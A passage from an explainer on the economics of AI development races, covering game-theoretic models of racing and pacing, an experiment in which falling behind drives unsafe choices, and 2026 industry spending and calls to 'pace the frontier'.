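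A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, and removing the contest alone lowers it by 63. But if each lab first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then lower it by only 27 more points. On average across the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the total reduction. That share is only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

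These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing on capability. In the theory, labs get nothing for serving customers, so there is no price war and no revenue to pay for research.

Even so, the table helps compare two effects of cheap AI. If rivals copy quickly, a head start is worth less, and the race in the second row is much slower and safer. But if cheap training brings in a fourth lab, the race gets faster and more dangerous. Gan also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Labs may then slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises.

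Complete openness would slow the race most. If every lab published its findings at once, no lab could get ahead, each would bear the full effect of the danger it added, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Today's open-weight models fall far short of this. They trail the frontier by months, and the leading developers keep their best methods private, so the leader still has a head start and labs still have a reason to race for it.

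### Slowing down without a government

The rivals in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

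When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they cannot keep racing, but they can sustain pacing, where they advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both paced themselves. If racing carries a constant risk of more than 5% a year, both would be better off pacing. They may still race, because each would like to get ahead while the other holds back. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when the firms are more patient.

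Secrecy makes an understanding between rival firms harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its best model for six months, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, because in their theory teams are most careful when nobody knows anyone's capability. With five teams and enmity between them (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60% under complete ignorance and 67% when everything is public. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, because AI developers can respond to what they learn, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' theory can't. It also suggests that fast copying helps by limiting how long a firm that breaks an understanding can stay ahead.

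### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They put participants in pairs, and each player chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff. It also raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

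The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players who disliked risk would choose safety more often. Neither prediction held. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

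Patterns that researchers find after their predictions have failed need a new experiment to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings. All of them faced the same amount of competition, so the study can't show that more competition makes people less careful. It does suggest that even a company that isn't fond of risk may copy a rival's risky behaviour. If falling behind makes people reckless, then cheap ways of catching up, such as distillation, could make followers more careful while giving leaders more reason to worry.

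### The frontier during the price war

The price war of 2026 is a first test of the two views. If cheap AI discouraged investment, spending plans should have fallen. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 forecasts that the four largest US cloud providers would spend over $500 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. By October 2026, after the main price cuts, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). They had spent about $410 billion in 2025.

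OpenAI also released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 between early September and November, and Anthropic replaced Opus 5 after two months. Some of these were small improvements, but frequent releases are what one would expect from companies that soon can't charge a premium for their older models.

This is better evidence against the first view than for the second, because spending might have risen just as much without a price war. Companies order data centres long in advance and use many of them to serve customers, and demand was growing so fast that Anthropic was short of chips. Investors may also take longer than a few months to react to lower margins.

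Companies' statements about slowing down fit the racing theories more closely. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

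Anthropic has nevertheless told investors that it will not slow down alone. Gan's scenario shows why a company might take that position. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a credible promise by one firm to slow down, because they expect its rivals to follow. The White House Accord doesn't settle the matter, since it contains nothing about speed.

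Critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. This is a reasonable worry, because a rule that stops leading companies from overtaking one another would also let each charge a premium for its model for longer. But a company can profit from a rule and still be right that it can't safely slow down without one. An agreement that covered only research speed and safety, and left companies free to compete on price, would address part of the criticism.

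Cheap models from outside the agreement are the harder problem. Suppose open models trail the frontier by six months and the leaders pause for a year. Followers that mainly distil the leaders' models would catch up and then slow down, because they would have nothing new to copy. Followers that can make their own advances, as DeepSeek has with efficient training, could take the lead by the end of the year. How long the leaders could safely pause therefore depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying, which nobody outside those companies knows.
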